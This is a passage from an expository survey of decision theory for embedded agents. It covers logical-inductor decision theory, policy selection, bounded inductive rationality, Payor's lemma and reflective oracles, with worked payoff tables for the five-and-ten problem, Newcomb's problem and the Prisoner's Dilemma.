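Garrabrant's second obstacle is related to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950. After tails, paying loses $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss.

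In Garrabrant's version, the agent again takes a $5 or a $10 bill each day. The agent also knows a random bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the predictor does not know. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 bill had b been 0. If b is 0, the agent gets only the bill it takes.

| Policy | Payoff when b is 0 | Payoff when b is 1 | Average |
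|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the 5 if b is 0 and the 10 if b is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Always take the 5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the 10 if b is 0 and the 5 if b is 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

Garrabrant makes this precise by giving the agent and the predictor separate logical inductors. The bits are sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves, with truth values chosen at random. The predictor learns each bit much later than the agent does, but it has a far more powerful inductor and knows exactly what the agent would do given either value. It can therefore foresee when the agent will explore, which removes the difficulty the agent had with an equally powerful predictor.

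The agent still learns to take the 10 every day. When b is 0, there is no reward to win, so taking the 10 earns $5 more. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0, which its present action cannot change, so taking the 10 again earns $5 more. The agent ends up with about $10 a day, whereas the second policy would have averaged $57.50.

Before learning the bit b, the agent would want to commit to taking the 5 if b is 0. If it could edit its own code, it would replace LIDT with a different decision theory. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability. He regards it as a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for our ability to understand what an agent using that theory would do.

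He argues that the problem is common, although it looks contrived. Someone who refuses to answer questions even when they have nothing to hide is at a small social disadvantage, but others can't infer from their silence that they have a secret. Similarly, a poker player who bets only on strong hands reveals when they have one, so it can be worth accepting a loss on a weak hand to make strong hands harder to detect.

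A Bayesian agent could solve the hidden-bit problem with updateless decision theory. Its current beliefs are its prior probabilities updated on its observations, so it can set aside its observation of b and use the prior to choose the best policy in the table. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its prices come from a long history of trading, and the prices from before it learned b don't reflect anything else it has learned since, including mathematics it may need to evaluate the policies.

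The problem is harder if b is a mathematical fact, such as the parity of a remote digit of π, because even an ordinary Bayesian prior is already certain of it. Garrabrant mentions universal inductors, an earlier attempt to give inductors the right kind of prior, but says they do not work for this purpose.

### Letting an early state choose the policy

Demski, posting as abramdemski, proposed using the inductor's own early prices in place of a prior. To act on day n, the agent picks a much earlier day f(n). On day 1,000,000, for example, f(n) might be 1,000. The agent then proceeds as follows:

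1. Run the inductor up to day f(n).
2. Use that day's prices to estimate the expected utility of various policies. A policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and returns an action.
3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploration.
4. Run the inductor up to day n, give its prices to the chosen policy and take the action it returns.

A policy can be as simple as following LIDT on day n, or running a version of FairBot that looks up the price of "my opponent cooperates". *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies that respond to only a few key beliefs, though it leaves open how to select them. The list of policies has to grow slowly, because otherwise most estimates would be poor and the policy with the highest estimate would often be one that the inductor had overrated.

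In the hidden-bit problem, the price of "b is 1" on day f(n) should be about 50 cents. The early state's estimates for the four policies are then roughly their averages in the table, so the agent chooses the second. Demski concludes that the agent also learns to pay in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, provided the inductor cannot work out the fact by day f(n).

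The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, the problem with a weak predictor that motivated asymptotic decision theory. Suppose the predictor has time to run the inductor only up to some day between f(n) and n. It can still work out which policy the early state chose, and it responds to that policy, so the early state does best to choose one-boxing. By day n the agent can compute what the predictor did, but the policy is already fixed.

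Another test is a kind of blackmail. The blackmailer is a good predictor and knows whether a rare disaster has struck. If either the disaster has struck or the agent will pay, but not both, the blackmailer sends the agent a letter asking for money. An agent that has received the letter may see paying as good news, because it would mean that there was no disaster. The early state assigns the disaster the same probability under either policy, so it chooses not to pay.

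Demski was less sure about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A plausible result is a policy he called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the price of "my opponent cooperates". If two NicerBots each start with a 50% chance of cooperating and raise it one percentage point at a time, they reach full cooperation. But this is not an equilibrium, since a player facing NicerBot gains by cooperating slightly less often than it does. Demski expected play to stay near NicerBot, but he had no proof and noted that little was known even about games between LIDT agents. The outcome could also be very different if the two agents used different functions f.

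Choosing f is the main difficulty. Day f(n) has to be late enough for the inductor to have sensible beliefs, but early enough that it has not learned the facts the agent should ignore. A slower-growing f lets the agent keep its commitments about easier calculations, but it also makes the agent learn more slowly and take stranger possibilities seriously. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. An early state of the inductor favors planting flowers only if it does not yet include the knowledge that the agent exists. If the deductive process starts with axioms about the agent, there may be no such state.

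In a comment on abramdemski's post, Richard Ngo asked why the agent could not use an even earlier state, from day f(f(n)), to decide how to use the state from day f(n). Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. The agent could give up control to entities that we do not think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

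Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that offers little insight, though he thought it solved more problems than any other trick known at the time. It does not solve Troll Bridge. It also fixes the policy in advance, so the agent cannot keep thinking about which policy is best unless the policy happens to include such reasoning.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Policy selection keeps the inductor and changes how the agent uses it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the inductor and judge an agent only by the rewards it receives. In each round, their agent chooses an action and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an action and promise a reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

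- **No overestimation:** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage:** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The rewards from these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more.

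Suppose a BRIA faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and one hypothesis always recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of $10. Every test of this hypothesis yields the promised $10, so the agent can estimate its reward at less than $10 on only finitely many days. Since the agent does not overestimate its rewards in the long run, it must get $10 on average, so it must take the $10 nearly every day.

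Unlike an LIDT agent, a BRIA has no conditional prices for a wealthy trader to distort, because each hypothesis promises a reward only for the action it recommends. The agent does not calculate what would happen if it acted differently. It still has to try other actions, but these tests can become rarer over time and need not be random.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can satisfy the criterion by constructing an agent that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer bid high. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n, so it eventually gets another chance. With this allowance, each hypothesis receives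 an unlimited amount over time, while the total paid out per round tends to zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

One alternative is to require that the agent randomize and keep its *regret* low, where regret is the difference between what the agent got and what the best available action would have yielded. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this can favor worse results. In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes the first option. The first option yields 1/4 + p/2, and the second yields p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes the second gets only 1/4 with no regret.

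BRIAs learn to take one box when the predictor is always right, because following a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000 always earns that amount. This argument does not apply to a predictor that cannot foresee the agent's tests. With such a predictor in Garrabrant's version, a hypothesis that recommended the 10 would do well in each test, just as the 10 does when an LIDT agent explores. Cooperation between BRIAs also depends on what the other player does during tests.

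Oesterheld and colleagues describe the possible outcomes in a *folk theorem*. It uses each player's maximin payoff, the most the player can guarantee itself with a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, which a player guarantees by defecting.

By the folk theorem for BRIAs, if a pattern of joint play gives each player more than its maximin payoff, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as one likes. Conversely, any BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses gets at least its maximin payoff on average in the long run.

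The theorem allows all of these patterns in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Long-run pattern | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| The players take turns being the only one to defect | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperate in 60% of rounds, and only player 1 defects in the rest | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Both cooperate in 1% of rounds, and both defect in the rest | 1.01 | 1.01 |

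For mutual cooperation, the proof constructs two agents that always estimate the same reward, such as 1.5. In most rounds, both cooperate and test no hypotheses. In a small fraction of rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than 1.5 while the other defects. A tested hypothesis then gets 1 if it recommends defecting and 0 if it recommends cooperating, which is less than it promised in either case. Each agent therefore has good evidence against every hypothesis that promises more than 1.5, and both keep cooperating.

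Here the opponent defects in exactly the rounds when the agent runs its tests, whereas the exploring LIDT agent's opponent keeps cooperating while the agent tries defection. Neither agent cooperates to influence later rounds, since a BRIA aims only at the reward in the current round. By contrast, methods that minimize regret always end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that BRIAs will arrive at it. The agents in the proof share a source of randomness, and their designer has coordinated their tests in advance, whereas FairBots can cooperate without either. Two BRIAs designed separately might reach the outcome in any other row of the table.

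### Payor's lemma

Another approach tries to adapt the FairBots' proof itself to probabilities. This is difficult because Löb's theorem fails when □ means "is probably true" instead of "is provable". A result by James Payor resembles Löb's theorem but needs weaker assumptions about □.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof takes six steps:

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because this is a tautology.
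2. PA can therefore turn any proof of x into a proof of □x → x, so PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
3. By hypothesis, PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give PA ⊢ □x → x.
5. Since PA proves this, PA ⊢ □(□x → x).
6. Steps 5 and 3 give PA ⊢ x.

The proof of Payor's lemma needs neither a self-referential sentence nor the condition □A → □□A, both of which the proof of Löb's theorem uses. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch lets x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. The lemma's hypothesis then holds, so everyone cooperates. A comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* likens this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others do too.

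For agents that act on proofs, the change makes little difference, because □x and □(□x → x) are equivalent in GL. The difference appears when □x means that x has a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* assumes a system that can reason about its own probabilities and follows two rules:

- If the system proves x, it proves that x has probability 1.
- If the system proves x → y, it proves that y is at least as probable as x.

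These rules are enough for all six steps. In step 2, for example, x → (□x → x) is a theorem, so □x → x is at least as probable as x. If the probability of x is above the threshold, so is the probability of □x → x.

The proof of Löb's theorem also requires getting from □(x → y) and □x to □y, even when x → y is only probable. If x → y and x each have probability 0.91, the probability of y may be as low as 0.82, which is below the threshold. The theorem's conclusion is also wrong for probabilities, because someone can be confident that they would be right if they came to believe x, and still think x very unlikely.

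Demski asked readers to check his mathematics and was not sure that his assumptions were reasonable. The two rules allow every sentence to have probability 1, which nobody would want. He had not shown that the rules stay consistent when the other laws of probability are added. They might not, because a system that reasons about its own probabilities can form sentences like the liar paradox. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma*, a later post, argues that the lemma holds in an existing logic that can reason about its own probabilities. Its author added in 2024 that the framing was "somewhat confused" and should not be taken literally, though he stood by some of the intuitions. According to a comment on that post, members of a group can have different thresholds, and they cooperate once the evidence that the group will cooperate exceeds every member's threshold.

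On any given day, a logical inductor can price a theorem below 1, which violates the first rule, so the lemma does not show that LIDT agents cooperate. The lemma also applies to a fixed strategy for a game in which someone has already defined cooperation. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski tried to turn the lemma into a general rule for choosing actions, like the one modal UDT bases on provability, but he had no such rule for probabilities.

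Cooperation that relies on Löb's theorem can depend on which proof system each agent uses, as when FairBot meets WaitFairBot₀. This is a practical reason to want a probabilistic version of Payor's Lemma, because if both agents are confident that PA and PA+1 are sound, it should hardly matter which of them each agent uses. As of May 2026, the LessWrong page *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

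### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) addresses mutual prediction without proofs or a logical inductor. In matching pennies, a player who can predict the opponent wins, so two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly. The paper avoids this contradiction with a hypothetical device that sometimes answers at random.

A *reflective oracle* takes a program and a number p, and answers yes if the program returns 1 with probability greater than p and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. The program may itself call the oracle.

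A program can ask an oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then do the opposite of the answer. A deterministic oracle would always be wrong about this program. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.5, and at that probability both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every program that is certain to halt and return 0 or 1.

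An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be the utilities, between 0 and 1, that the agent would get from the first and second actions. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If u₁ is 0.8 and u₀ is 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. The environment may contain other agents that use the same oracle.

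Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, they choose heads or tails with equal probability, which modal agents cannot do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defect because they follow causal decision theory, so accurate mutual prediction is not enough for cooperation.

Later work added learning. A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents if it starts by giving their true strategies positive probability, called a *grain of truth*. This is hard to arrange when the opponents are also Bayesian, because their best strategies depend on their beliefs about the first player. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to define a large class of agents that can hold such beliefs about one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025)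 completed and corrected that work. Its class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with beliefs over the class.

When these Bayesian players repeat a known game forever, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. If they do not know the game, they can still converge by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that convergence does not ensure cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on the players' initial beliefs and on chance.

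No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one more and more closely, but the program cannot compute how close its approximation is at any given time. A reflective oracle removes the problem that logical inductors address, since an agent could query it for a remote digit of π. Demski and Garrabrant call reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain of truth problem, but they add that agents based on them still have major limitations.

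### Agents that predict their own actions

Agents that use reflective oracles can cooperate rather than defect. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine reflective oracles with evidential reasoning. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice and therefore cooperates.

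LIDT also uses evidential reasoning, but exploration hides the connection between the agent's choices and those of its imitator. Agents in the newer framework can expect a connection from the start because their prior gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and two agents running the same program take less code to describe than two running unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

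They also define a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. They prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if the agents have a grain of truth, and they use reflective oracles to meet that condition. The result does not guarantee cooperation unless the agents are exact copies, because two agents that regard their choices as unrelated could each find defection best and still be in equilibrium.
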